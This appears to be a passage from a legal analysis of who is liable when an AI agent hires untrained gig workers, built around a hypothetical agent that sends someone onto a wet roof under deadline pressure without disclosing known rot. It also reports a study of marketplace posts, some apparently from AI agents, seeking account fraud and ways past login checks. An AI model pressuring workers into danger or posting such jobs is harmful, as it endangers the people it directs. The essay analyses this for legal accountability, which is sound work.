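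Suppose an AI agent that manages houses has access to years of inspection reports, repair invoices and tenant emails. One report warns of rotten boards under the shingles, but the agent posts a roofing job without mentioning them. If a human manager had read the report, agency law would usually treat the company as knowing what the manager knew. That rule less clearly applies to software, which is not an agent in the legal sense. But the worker would not need to prove actual knowledge, because it is enough that the company should have known. That nobody remembered an old report is a much weaker excuse when the company's own software can search all its records in seconds.

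The exception may also cover more when the worker has no training. In *Gonzalez*, Groban noted that a window washer, not being a roofer, could not be expected to spot every defect in a roof. Someone with no trade could reasonably miss even more. A warning therefore has to be one the particular worker can understand, and a link to a 60-page survey would probably not count for someone with three hours to do the job.

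*Kinsman* applies only to hirers who own or occupy the property. If an insurer's AI agent sent someone to photograph a customer's roof, the worker would need another argument. Cuéllar left open whether hirers who do not control the land must also disclose hidden dangers before they can hand over responsibility for them.

### Known hazards and pressure to continue

Luis Gonzalez ran a window-washing company that specialised in hard-to-reach windows and skylights. One of his customers, John Mathis, had a large skylight in a flat roof. To clean it, Gonzalez used a path about 20 inches wide between a low wall and the edge of the roof, which had no guardrail and nowhere to attach a harness. Loose grit made the path slippery. Gonzalez had told Mathis's housekeeper and accountant that the roof was dangerous and needed repair. Months later, in August 2012, the housekeeper sent him up to tell his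 employees to use less water, and he fell off the roof on the way back.

A lower court thought Mathis could be liable if Gonzalez had no reasonable way to protect himself. Groban, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this. Gonzalez knew about the hazard, so it was his job to decide whether he could do the work safely, and to refuse if he could not. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a homeowner would have to assess a specialist's safety precautions, which would defeat the purpose of hiring one.

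Gonzalez also argued that the housekeeper had exercised retained control by sending him onto the roof. The court disagreed because she had not told him which way to walk or influenced his choice of precautions. Her instruction to use less water affected how he worked, but it had nothing to do with the fall. Deployers' lawyers will compare their agents to this housekeeper. The comparison is fair if an agent just asks a contractor to check the skylight, but less convincing if it also gives a route, a camera angle and a deadline that leaves no time to fetch a harness.

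Groban expressly left undecided what happens when a contractor tells the hirer that a hazard makes the work unsafe and the hirer puts undue pressure on the contractor to carry on. An AI agent could easily apply such pressure without anyone intending it. Suppose a worker writes that the roof is too wet, and the agent, which has a goal and a deadline but no rule for this situation, replies that payment requires photographs by four o'clock. Whether or not that amounts to retained control in California, it would look terrible to a jury. The agent should instead stop the job and contact the responsible person whenever a worker reports that the work is unsafe.

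### Directing strangers for a reward

The hirer rule comes from cases about building firms and tradespeople, but someone who answers a $60 job post may be more like a contestant in a radio giveaway.

In July 1970 the Los Angeles station KHJ, which was popular with teenagers, sent a disc jockey called "The Real Don Steele" around the city in a conspicuous red car. The station broadcast where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet a condition won a cash prize, which was $25 in one broadcast. Two teenagers who had arrived too late at one stop followed him to the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. His wife and children won a verdict of $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers.

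Writing for a unanimous court in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.*, Justice Mosk (1975) upheld the verdict against the station. The station argued that it had no duty to control other people's driving. Mosk answered that the family was suing over a risk the station had created by setting up a race on public roads, not over a failure to step in, and that anyone who creates a risk must take ordinary care. It made no difference that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. The teenagers' carelessness did not excuse the station either, because that carelessness was what made the contest dangerous. Mosk distinguished the contest from an ordinary shop sale, in which customers may hurry because stock is limited but nobody urges them on by radio.

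The same court had already imposed a duty of care in *Schwartz v. Helms Bakery* (1967), where a car hit a four-year-old who was crossing the street to buy a doughnut from a bakery truck. Justice Tobriner held that the bakery and its driver took on this duty towards the boy by directing him to a place to meet the truck.

A later radio contest led to a much larger award. In January 2007 the Sacramento station KDND ran "Hold Your Wee for a Wii", in which contestants drank as much water as they could without going to the toilet to try to win a games console. A listener phoned in to warn that this could kill someone, but the station continued the contest. Jennifer Strange, a 28-year-old mother of three, died of water intoxication later that day. In *Strange v. Entercom* (2009), a jury ordered the local company that ran the station to pay her family about $16.6 million.

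Strange's case is closer to the roof worker's than *Weirum* is, because the person who accepted the challenge was the one who died. She volunteered, as the roof worker did, and the jury still held the organiser responsible. The listener's phone call resembles a message that an AI agent receives during a job and does not pass on. However, a trial verdict does not bind other courts, and the cases differ in that Strange was in the studio, where staff could see her.

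These cases would help people who are hurt by an agent's job but were not hired to do it, such as a pedestrian hit by a worker racing to meet a deadline. They would also help where an agent offers money to whichever stranger arrives first. A worker who has accepted a paid job is in a weaker position, because the deployer will argue that the more specific rule about contractors applies. The worker's lawyer should reply that the rule is for people who run their own business, not for someone who once accepted $60 to climb a roof.

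### Whether the worker is really an employee

Courts decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at the relationship, so a hirer cannot make someone a contractor just by using the word in the terms and conditions. Under the traditional common-law test, courts mainly consider who has the right to control the physical work. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a shop clerk, whose hours and tasks the owner sets, with an electrician who fixes the shop's lights using his own tools and judgment.

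California applies a stricter test, known as the ABC test, to wage claims and, since July 2020, to workers' compensation. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all three of these things:

- A: the worker is free from the hirer's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business;
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind as the work.

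An agent's close instructions are a problem under part A, but part C may be harder for the deployer to meet, because an agent that picks whoever lives nearby will often pick someone with no independent business in that kind of work. If any one part is not met, the worker is an employee. The statute has many exemptions, and courts still use other tests for some purposes, including an employer's liability for harm a worker does to others.

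If the roof worker were an employee, the hirer rule would no longer matter, and the worker would generally have workers' compensation instead of a negligence claim. That might be adequate for a broken leg but not for a catastrophic injury, because compensation schemes do not pay the full range of damages. But Kennard points out that an employer without the required insurance loses its protection from lawsuits. A deployer that has never thought of itself as an employer may well lack that insurance.

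JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. That is partly right, but courts distinguish between specifying a result and controlling how someone achieves it. An order for "twelve photographs, one of each slope and chimney" specifies a result in detail, whereas "Climb to the ridge, turn left and send me a picture every two minutes" controls how the worker does the job. An hour of such supervision is still weaker evidence of employment than months of it.

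The best-known decision on control by software is *Uber v Aslam* (2021), in which the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers". In British employment law, workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not all the protections of employees. The court relied on what happened in practice rather than on the written terms, which described the drivers as independent businesses that contracted with passengers. Uber set the fares, decided how much drivers knew about a trip before accepting it, and used ratings to manage them.

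Other courts have disagreed about similar drivers. JURIST reports that an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, and that France's highest court changed its position in July 2025 after Uber altered its app. The European Union is introducing a presumption of employment for platform work, but the presumption mostly concerns the platform. American agency law is also unsettled. In *From Fidelity to Precarity*, Westbrook (2024) notes that the gig economy emerged after the 2006 Restatement, and that it is unclear how responsible firms are for workers they call subcontractors.

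A deployer that directs a worker closely is more likely to be the worker's employer or, if the worker is a contractor, to be liable for retaining control over the work. Directing the worker less closely is legally safer but leaves an untrained person to work out the dangers alone. The better solution is to hire someone who does not need close direction, such as a roofer or a drone operator for a job on a roof.

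### English law

English courts start from a position similar to California's, though they have no presumption as elaborate. A client does not normally owe a contractor the safe system of work that an employer owes its staff.

*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) concerned Gordon Bates, a doctor who examined job applicants for the bank. More than 100 of them alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the forms, but it paid him a fee for each report and he had many other patients and clients. The Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because he was in business on his own account. The ruling would matter if an AI agent hired a second contractor to hold the ladder and that person let go. The deployer would not be liable for the ladder-holder's carelessness if they ran a real business, but the answer is less certain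 for a casual gig worker.

Some duties remain with the person who owes them even if a contractor does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. Independent contractors had provided the teacher and the lifeguard. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable for the contractors' negligence, because the school had taken charge of a vulnerable child and had handed over part of its own duty to look after her. An adult who accepts a job online would probably not be owed a duty of this kind, but an employee would, since an employer's duty to provide safe work is one of the oldest duties that cannot be delegated.

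The roof worker might argue for employee status in England too. In *Lane v Shire Roofing* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a self-employed roofer who fell from a ladder on a small job was an employee of the firm that hired him. The judges thought it particularly important to recognise employment where safety was at stake. But that firm was a roofing company, and a property company is a less obvious employer of roof workers.

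The worker could also sue under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires whoever controls a property to take reasonable care for visitors' safety. The Act lets an occupier expect people to guard against the ordinary risks of their own trade, but only "so far as the occupier leaves him free to do so". That defence is of little help to a deployer whose agent hires someone without a trade or dictates how they work. English law therefore protects an untrained worker better than California's does, though the occupier can still argue that the danger was obvious.

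### When the deployer is a private individual

A homeowner can run the same kind of agent as a property company, and California's hirer rule protects both. Privette and Mathis, the hirers in their cases, were both individuals. Groban thought homeowners usually had even less reason than general contractors to understand a tradesperson's precautions.

It is also harder to show that an individual was careless. Courts expect a company that hires people through software every week to test the software and set limits on it. They would expect less from someone who used a finished product once, as long as that person followed the instructions and did not ignore obvious warnings. It is also harder to show that an individual should have known about a problem. If only the agent had opened a surveyor's report in the homeowner's inbox, a court might hesitate to find that the homeowner should have known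 its contents.

Employment status probably helps the worker less against a homeowner. A homeowner has no "usual course of business" under part B of the ABC test, although parts A and C still apply. California's workers' compensation law also excludes many casual household workers, including those who worked fewer than 52 hours for the household in the 90 days before the injury. A worker hurt on a one-hour job would therefore have to sue for negligence, and any compensation might depend on whether the homeowner's insurance covered the accident. These limits don't protect a homeowner from a negligence claim if they personally told the agent to get someone onto a wet roof by three o'clock.

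### The roof job

In California, the property company would argue that the worker was a contractor who saw the wet shingles and chose to climb, just as Gonzalez knew about the slippery path. *Kinsman* would not help the worker, because the hazard was visible. The worker's best negligence argument is that the company needed only photographs, but its agent told the worker to get them by climbing and set a deadline that left no time for the roof to dry. The company would reply that climbing was the job itself, not a way of doing it, and Cuéllar admits that this line can be hard to draw. Because the deadline ruled out the most obvious precaution, the worker has a better argument than Gonzalez did, but could still lose. Claiming workers' compensation as an employee would probably be wiser, because the company could hardly prove that someone who had never worked on a roof had an established business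 doing such work. A negligence claim would have a better chance in England or in a state with a more generous rule on retained control, though a court would probably reduce the damages because the worker climbed after seeing the roof was wet.

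## What work-safety statutes add

A negligence claim starts only after someone is hurt, and the property company can respond that the worker saw the wet shingles and climbed anyway. Work-safety statutes penalise a business for exposing people to a danger it could reasonably have removed, so an inspector could act against the company even if the worker had come down unhurt. In Britain and Australia, the main duties also apply to a business whether or not it employs the person at risk.

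These statutes don't compensate the worker. Fines go to the state, and neither country's statute lets an injured person sue for breach of its general duties. A conviction may help the worker prove carelessness in a separate negligence claim, but for a deployer the statutes are mainly a reason not to post the job.

### Britain

In Britain, section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* protects a firm's own employees. Section 3 also requires an employer to run its business so that other people "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety", as far as is reasonably practicable. *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, published by Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists three conditions for this duty. The duty-holder must be an employer or a self-employed person, the person at risk must not be the duty-holder's employee, and the risk must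 come from the conduct of the duty-holder's business.

The leading case on contractors is *R v Associated Octel* (1996). Octel ran a chemical plant in Cheshire and hired a specialist firm to repair the lining of a tank. One of the firm's employees was cleaning the inside with acetone from an open bucket when a light bulb broke and the vapour caught fire, burning him badly. Octel argued that the repair was the contractor's business, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction. Johnstone (2019) explains in *Regulating work health and safety in multilateral business arrangements* that the duty is personal to the employer, who cannot delegate it. Octel could use contractors, but its arrangements with them had to include reasonably practicable precautions for how they would do the work. California's negligence rule is close to the opposite, because it presumes that a hirer hands over responsibility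 for safety along with the job.

Some work falls outside the hirer's business. Lord Hoffmann's examples in *Octel* included cleaning the office curtains at the dry cleaner's and repairing the sales manager's car in a garage. Photographing storm damage on a house that a company rents out is much closer to that company's business. Section 4 of the same Act puts a separate duty on people who control non-domestic premises, so it would not help a contractor on the roof of a tenant's home. Section 3 would, because it depends on the hirer's business, whatever the type of premises.

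AI agents expose a weakness in section 3 that hardly mattered in 1974. A company with no employees is not an employer, and it cannot be self-employed because the Act's definition covers only individuals. A company that had no staff and used an AI agent to hire contractors for every task might therefore owe nobody a duty under section 3. The property company has at least one manager on its payroll, so section 3 applies to it.

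A breach can lead to an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison, according to Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*. But Section 3 is so broad that HSE has a policy, *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* (2025), to help inspectors decide which incidents to investigate.

Many of the more detailed British rules used to protect only employees. In 2020 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, which represents couriers and private-hire drivers among others, challenged this in the High Court. The union argued that European directives on workplace safety covered "workers", a wider group than employees, and that Britain had not carried them out properly. The court agreed that Britain had fallen short on protective equipment and on protecting people from punishment if they leave work because of serious and imminent danger. Since April 2022,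 British regulations have required businesses to provide protective equipment to these workers as well as employees.

That change could help the roof worker if a court decided that they had agreed to do the job personally and were not running a business with the property company as a customer. Someone who has never worked on a roof has a fair argument that they were not running such a business. If the court accepted both points, the company would have had to provide suitable equipment, such as a harness, free of charge for any climb that went ahead.

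### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every road in every mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and could leave out a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them. The Board lost because it had relied on the cost of shoring up every road, even though some roads were safer than others.

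This is stricter than the formula for negligence, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L. Here the business must take the precaution unless

B ≫ P × L

where ≫ means "is grossly larger than". In the earlier made-up figures for the roof job, P × L was $600. Suppose a mobile lifting platform with an operator cost $1,200. A business that went without it would not be careless under the negligence formula, but it would probably be in breach of the statute, because twice the expected loss is hardly a gross disproportion. A $30,000 scaffold for a few photographs would be one.

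No court has fixed the ratio, though the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s used a factor of up to three for risks to workers. A court would also ask why the job was necessary. A business that cannot afford to make a climb safe can usually cancel it, losing only the value of the photographs.

Hiring a specialist can sometimes be enough to meet the duty. In *Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012), a man died while contractors were loading crates of chickens with a forklift. Australia's High Court overturned the poultry company's conviction because the jury had not received proper directions on whether it was reasonable for the company to rely on experienced contractors. Johnstone notes that the court held the duty does not require every possible step. A deployer could make this argument if it sent a specialist such as a roofer or drone operator, but not if its agent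 picked whoever lived nearest.

In Britain, the defendant must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, whereas in Australia the prosecution must prove that the defendant did not.

### Australia

Every Australian state and territory except Victoria has enacted a version of Safe Work Australia's model work health and safety (WHS) law, the *Model WHS Bill* (2025). The model law puts its main duty on any "person conducting a business or undertaking" (PCBU), whether or not it operates for profit. Johnstone traces this approach to a 2008 national review, which concluded that the person who controls how work is done may be neither an employer nor self-employed. A company that has an AI agent but no staff is still a PCBU, though the agent itself is not.

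The definition of a worker is just as wide, covering anyone who carries out work "in any capacity" for a PCBU, including contractors, subcontractors and volunteers. Under section 19(1), which Johnstone quotes, a PCBU must ensure the health and safety of workers it engages or causes someone else to engage, and of workers whose activities it influences or directs, "while the workers are at work in the business or undertaking". As in Britain, the duty goes only as far as is reasonably practicable. Johnstone cites a dictionary definition of "influence" that includes acting on someone indirectly or imperceptibly, so a deployer would gain little by arguing that its agent only made suggestions.

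Several companies can owe this duty over the same job. None of them can transfer it, and each must carry it out as far as it can influence and control the matter, even if a contract claims to take that capacity away. If the property company's terms said that the worker was solely responsible for safety, the company would still owe its duty in full. Section 46 also requires duty-holders to consult each other, cooperate and coordinate their work. An agent that posts a job without telling the platform it involves a wet roof leaves out information the platform needs for that.

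Directors and senior managers have a duty of their own under section 27. They must take reasonable steps to understand the hazards of the company's operations, make sure it has the resources and procedures to deal with them, and verify that people use those procedures. Johnstone stresses that a director can breach this duty even if the company has not breached its own. A director who let an AI agent hire people for months and never asked what jobs it was posting would probably struggle to show that they had taken these steps.

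Section 84 also lets workers stop or refuse work that puts them at serious and immediate risk, and section 47 requires a PCBU to consult the workers a safety matter affects. Johnstone doubts how much gig workers will benefit from the consultation rules, since many of them move on before anyone can consult them. On a three-hour job, the PCBU would at least have to ask the worker about the roof and wait for the answer.

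#### Private householders

Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act* explains that householders who hire someone for one-off repairs are not meant to be persons conducting a business or undertaking (PCBUs), although a householder who employs a nanny may be. A landlord may also be a PCBU in some circumstances. The main duty would probably not apply if a homeowner's AI agent had posted the roof job for the homeowner's own house. Johnstone thinks legislatures should say when a household counts as an undertaking, because the law is unclear.

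He points to section 29 as a fallback, because it requires anyone "at a workplace", including a householder, to take reasonable care not to harm others there. That covers a householder who is at home talking to the roofer, but it fits less well when the householder is away from the site and an AI agent is giving the orders.

#### Platforms and developers

Johnstone has no doubt that digital platforms are PCBUs, and he thinks one that brings buyers and sellers of labour together probably "causes" workers to be engaged. The harder question is whether the worker is at work in the platform's business or only in the client's. If only in the client's, the platform still owes a weaker duty under section 19(2) to avoid putting other people at risk through its own work. In older cases about agencies that supply staff to other firms, courts found that an agency could always exercise control by refusing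 to send anyone until the site was safe. A platform could similarly refuse to publish a job.

In April and May 2026, Safe Work Australia consulted on a paper, *Improving work health and safety for workers using crowd platforms*, that raises the possibility of a new duty on platform operators. The paper defines crowd platforms as those where workers bid for jobs and clients choose among them, unlike services such as food delivery, where the platform's algorithm assigns the work. An AI agent blurs that distinction because software chooses the worker, but the software belongs to the client.

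The Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation (2026) supports the idea in a submission on behalf of care workers. It lists four unresolved questions: whether the platform is a PCBU, whether people are "at work" in its business when they use it to find jobs, whether a client at home is a PCBU, and whether workers take on the main duty themselves by agreeing to be contractors. The Housing Industry Association (2026), which represents builders, replied that the existing duty is already wide enough, that the consultation paper offers no evidence that these platforms contribute to accidents, and that guidance would be enough. The builders are probably right about deployers that are businesses, because section 19 plainly covers them. But the nurses have the better case on platforms that only introduce workers to clients, because guidance cannot settle whose business the worker is "at work in".

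The model law applies less clearly to developers. It puts duties on what Safe Work Australia's *Guide to the Model Work Health and Safety Act* calls "upstream" duty-holders, such as those who design or supply "plant" for use at work. Plant includes any machinery, appliance or tool, along with its components. The software inside a crane would seem to qualify as a component, but an AI agent that sends messages is harder to fit within the definition. Supply happens when the customer takes possession, and nobody takes possession of a model that runs on the developer's servers. A court might still treat the agent as a tool designed for use at work, but a developer could contest every step of that argument.

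### New South Wales and work allocated by AI

New South Wales has amended its version of the law to deal with software directly. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* received assent on 18 February 2026, according to NSW Parliament's record. The bill defines a "digital work system" as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A company that hires through an online marketplace would seem to be using one even if a human writes the job post.

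SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, summarises the changes in the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*. One clause makes clear that a business's main duty includes protecting workers from risks created by its use of digital work systems. A new section 21A requires the business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that "the allocation of work by a digital work system" does not endanger a worker's health or safety.

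Section 21A also names risks that the business has to consider. The bill as the lower house passed it (2026), which the upper house later amended, listed excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive monitoring and unlawful discrimination. These are complaints that warehouse staff and delivery riders make. The list does not include sending an unqualified person to do something dangerous, so applying section 21A to the roof job would mean relying on its general wording, which is wide enough to cover it.

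The Act also helps unions inspect the software. Union officials who hold an entry permit can already inspect a system relevant to a suspected breach. The new power will let them require the business to give reasonable assistance with the inspection, on between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A three-hour job will be over long before the notice period ends, so the inspection will depend on whether the deployer has kept the agent's instructions and messages.

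Most of this was not yet in force in mid-2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, only the provisions for writing guidelines on the union power had started. The rest will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the regulator publishes those guidelines. The regulator had planned three rounds of consultation first. But SafeWork NSW describes the clause on the main duty as a clarification of existing law, so a business that exposes a worker to danger through its AI agent can already be in breach.

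The minister responsible, Sophie Cotsis, told parliament that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact" (McCabes, *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from digital work systems*). Other states may follow. A review of the model law, published in October 2026, called for a national AI strategy that would address how software allocates work, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions (2026).

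### The United States

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to give their employees a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to follow the standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Neither duty protects genuinely self-employed people, because they are not employees.

OSHA's multi-employer policy, which dates from 1999, widens the range of companies that can be at fault. On a site with several employers, inspectors can cite any that created a hazard, exposed its own employees to it, was responsible for correcting it, or had general control of the site. In 2018 a federal appeals court confirmed that OSHA could cite a general contractor, Hensel Phelps, for a hazard to a subcontractor's employees.

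For OSHA to cite anyone, the people in danger must still be somebody's employees. If a roofing firm had taken the job and sent a crew, and the property company's agent had supervised the site closely enough to count as controlling it, OSHA might have cited the property company. Because the agent instead hired one untrained contractor, OSHA may have no breach to cite. The Act therefore gives that contractor less protection than a roofing firm's crew, even though the contractor needs it more.

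This gap doesn't affect workers who can show that they were really employees. In federal cases, employee status depends mainly on the common-law test of control. About twenty states, including California, run their own safety schemes for private employers and may apply different rules.

### The three regimes compared

| | Britain | Australia (model law) | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
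| **Who is protected** | Employees, and others whom the business puts at risk | Anyone working for a business in any capacity, and others it puts at risk | Employees |
| **Who owes the duty** | Employers and some self-employed people | Any PCBU; its officers must exercise due diligence | Employers |
| **Private individual hiring for their own home** | Usually not caught | Usually not caught for one-off repairs | Not caught for ordinary household work |
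| **Maximum penalties** | Unlimited fine and two years in prison | Fines in three categories, with amounts varying by state; up to 20 years in prison for industrial manslaughter | In 2025, $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one; six months in prison for a first wilful violation that kills an employee |
| **Deployer** | Yes, if it has employees | Yes, if it is a business | Only if the person at risk is an employee, its own or another firm's |
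| **Platform** | Possibly, if the risk comes from how it runs its business | A PCBU, but how much it owes is disputed | Rarely, unless it employs the worker |
| **Developer** | Possibly, but untested | Possibly, but untested | Rarely, unless it employs the worker |

### The roof job under Australian law

Suppose the house is in Sydney. The property company conducts a business, so it is a PCBU, and the person it hired is a worker, even if an independent contractor. The company engaged the worker and directed the work through its agent, which specified the climb and set the deadline. Courts have treated maintenance and repairs as part of a firm's undertaking, and recording damage to a rental house for the insurer is hard to separate from letting houses. The company therefore owed the main duty under section 19.

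Whether the company broke that duty depends on what was reasonably practicable, and section 18 lists what to weigh. A fall from a wet two-storey roof is fairly likely for someone with no training, and it can kill. The company knew there had been storms overnight and ought to have known that roofs stay wet after rain. It could have got the pictures in other ways, such as using a drone or a camera on a long pole, or waiting for a dry day. Cost is considered only after the business has assessed the risk and the ways of reducing it, and the drone operator would have cost only $190 more than the worker's fee.

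Section 17 also requires a business to eliminate a risk if it reasonably can, and to minimise it if it can't. A drone keeps everyone off the roof, so the company could not comply by having its agent add "please wear a harness" to the post.

The company would be in breach as soon as the worker was on the wet roof, even if no one fell. It could argue that the worker could see the wet shingles, but that defence would be much weaker than it is in California. Under the Australian law, workers must take reasonable care of themselves, and a worker who runs a business is also a PCBU, but these duties do not cancel the company's. The company's directors would have to explain what they had done to find out which jobs the agent was posting.

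The platform's position depends on what it could control. The post contained the word "roof", and a simple filter could have held the job until a human had checked it. If the platform had had no way of knowing that the job involved a roof, it could reasonably have done little. A prosecutor would still have to show that the worker was at work in the platform's business, or that the platform's own work had put the worker at risk. The two developers would argue that they neither engaged nor directed anyone, and that software running on a server is not plant. As the law is now worded, a prosecutor with limited time would almost certainly start with the property company.

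## What the platform owes the worker

If the roof worker sues the platform, its first defence will be the terms of service that the worker accepted on signing up.

### What platforms promise

Under Taskrabbit's terms of 21 February 2024, users agree that the company does not "supervise, scope, direct, control or monitor" anyone's work (Taskrabbit, 2024). It may check workers' identities and criminal records, but it leaves the client to verify that they have the skills or licences for a job. The client and the worker can use the site's chat to discuss hazards, "whether visible or concealed", before the worker schedules the job.

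These terms assume a client who knows the house and can judge a roofer. If the client is an AI agent, perhaps nobody in the chat has ever seen the roof. Taskrabbit lets a client authorise "someone other than the Client" to book a job and direct the worker, and holds the client responsible for whatever that person does. An AI agent probably doesn't count as "someone", but account holders are also responsible for everything that happens under their password, so a deployer would struggle to deny responsibility for a booking its agent had made.

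Other clauses protect Taskrabbit. Workers declare that they customarily run an independent business of the same kind as the work, which is almost exactly part C of California's ABC test. They also set their own rates and use their own tools, as California requires before exempting a referral agency from that test. A court would still look at the facts, and the exemption excludes high-hazard industries and most construction. If a court holds Taskrabbit liable, the terms cap a worker's damages at what clients paid that worker through the site in the previous six months, so the cap would be zero for someone injured on their first job.

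Marketplaces built for AI agents take a similar position. Claw Earn lets buyers post tasks for workers to complete, and its operator "acts solely as a technology platform" under AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*. RentAHuman invites people on its front page to "post anything". The page mentions profile verification, proof of work and escrow, but not insurance or any screening of jobs. Becher reported in March that a verified account costs $9.99 a month. Neither paying that fee nor passing an identity check shows that someone can work at height.

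### Which disclaimers courts refuse to enforce

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract or notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Taskrabbit's terms accordingly leave its liability for death and personal injury intact for residents of every country except the United States. If Taskrabbit's negligence caused a fall, a worker in Manchester could therefore seek full damages from the company, while a worker in Los Angeles would have to overcome the terms' cap on liability.

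American states differ on whether people can sign away the right to sue for future injuries. Louisiana's Civil Code voids any clause that excludes liability for physical injury in advance. Virginia's Supreme Court took the same view in *Hiett v. Lake Barcroft* (1992), a claim by a triathlon competitor paralysed after diving into a lake. California enforces many releases for gyms and sports, but not if the defendant was grossly negligent. It also rejects releases that affect the public interest. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), its Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had required a patient to sign. The court asked, among other things, whether the service was essential and whether the customer had any power to bargain or was under the provider's control.

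The roof worker could argue that people need paid work more than they need a gym, and that nobody can negotiate a website's terms. The platform would answer that the worker could have used another site and was never under its control. I am not confident that either side would win.

The worker would have a stronger claim as the platform's employee, because American courts generally don't let employers use contracts to avoid liability for negligently injuring their staff. Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asked who the employer is when an AI agent sends a gig worker to photograph warehouse equipment and the worker breaks an ankle. The platform is one candidate, but a weak one if it lets the client set the price, hours and instructions.

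Taskrabbit's arbitration clause is probably more likely to survive a court challenge than its liability cap, because American courts usually enforce such clauses. The clause sends most American and Canadian disputes to a private arbitrator individually. Arbitration does not reduce the duty of care, but it sets no precedent that later workers can use.

A platform does not owe the worker a duty just because a court strikes out its disclaimer. Unless the platform had a special relationship with the worker or had promised to help, the worker has to show that the platform itself was careless, most obviously by publishing the post without checking it.

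### An early test of screening

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded RentAHuman's 303 public job posts to see what people were using the site for and to test how much a simple check could have caught. The same download showed that the site's bounty count was inflated.

RentAHuman's servers give every account an identifier that shows how it connects. Of 303 posts, 204 came through the website and 99 (32.7%) through software channels, with 52 using the programming interface and 47 the Model Context Protocol server. Yet 300 posts were labelled "human", including all 99 from software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whether a person or software was hiring them.

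Posting a job through a software channel does not prove that an AI agent was acting alone, since a person can write a script or approve each post. Some of the behaviour looks automatic, though. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Other posts listed an address for workers' results that works only on the poster's computer. The count could also be too low, because software that operates a browser looks like a person using the website.

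The median job paid $25 per worker, and more than a third paid less than $10. Mehta and Deshkumar each read every post and marked whether it was abusive, without seeing the other's marks. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of posts on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They report a kappa of 0.86, which is too high for their own data. They disagreed on 24 posts, so p₀ was 0.92, and with two possible marks kappa could then be at most about 0.84. If roughly one post in six was abusive, as their final count suggests, kappa was nearer 0.7, which is still decent agreement.

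The paper sorts the abuse into six kinds: account fraud, impersonation, scouting of places and people, paid social-media engagement, getting past login checks, and referral fraud. These add up to 35 posts, but the screening test counts 51 abusive posts, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for that test. One flagged requests to create accounts, another flagged contact through outside apps such as WhatsApp, and another flagged posts that offered many places at a very low price. Together the rules flagged 52 posts, 51 of them abusive and one harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the posts and tested them on the same posts, so the rules would probably be less accurate on new ones. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms, and they accept that a careful poster could get round the rules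 by rewording. The data come from one site on one day, and more than half the posts date from the site's launch week.

The bigger problem for the roof worker is that none of the seven rules covers danger to the person doing the job. The roof post offered one place at $60, required no passwords and kept all contact on the site, so it would have passed all seven.

The study is still useful for estimating how much work a check would take. After launch week, RentAHuman was getting about 10 to 15 public posts a day. If the platform had flagged 17% of them, as the seven rules did, a human reviewer would have had two or three a day to read. If it had held every job that required physical work, which was nearly half of the listings in YeckehZaare's May audit, the reviewer would have had five to seven. Either workload is small enough that the platform can hardly call checking impractical.

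One of the researchers also applied for a job following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The same thing could happen with physical work. RentAHuman's instructions for connecting an agent, copied in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, describe a type of post in which people upload photographs immediately instead of applying. If the property company's agent had posted the roof job that way, several people might have climbed onto the roof before anyone had chosen any of them.

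RentAHuman has changed since February, though not much in this respect. None of the February posts had an agent or bot label, but some of the listings in YeckehZaare's May audit did. By July the site had spending controls for agents' wallets, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*. Neither the May instructions nor the December front page mentions screening jobs.

The company can evidently restrict use of its site. When the Iranian lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary registered as a worker, the site displayed a message that bounties were not available in his country. It is hard to see why the company could not also block a post containing the words "climb onto the roof".

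### Immunity in the United States

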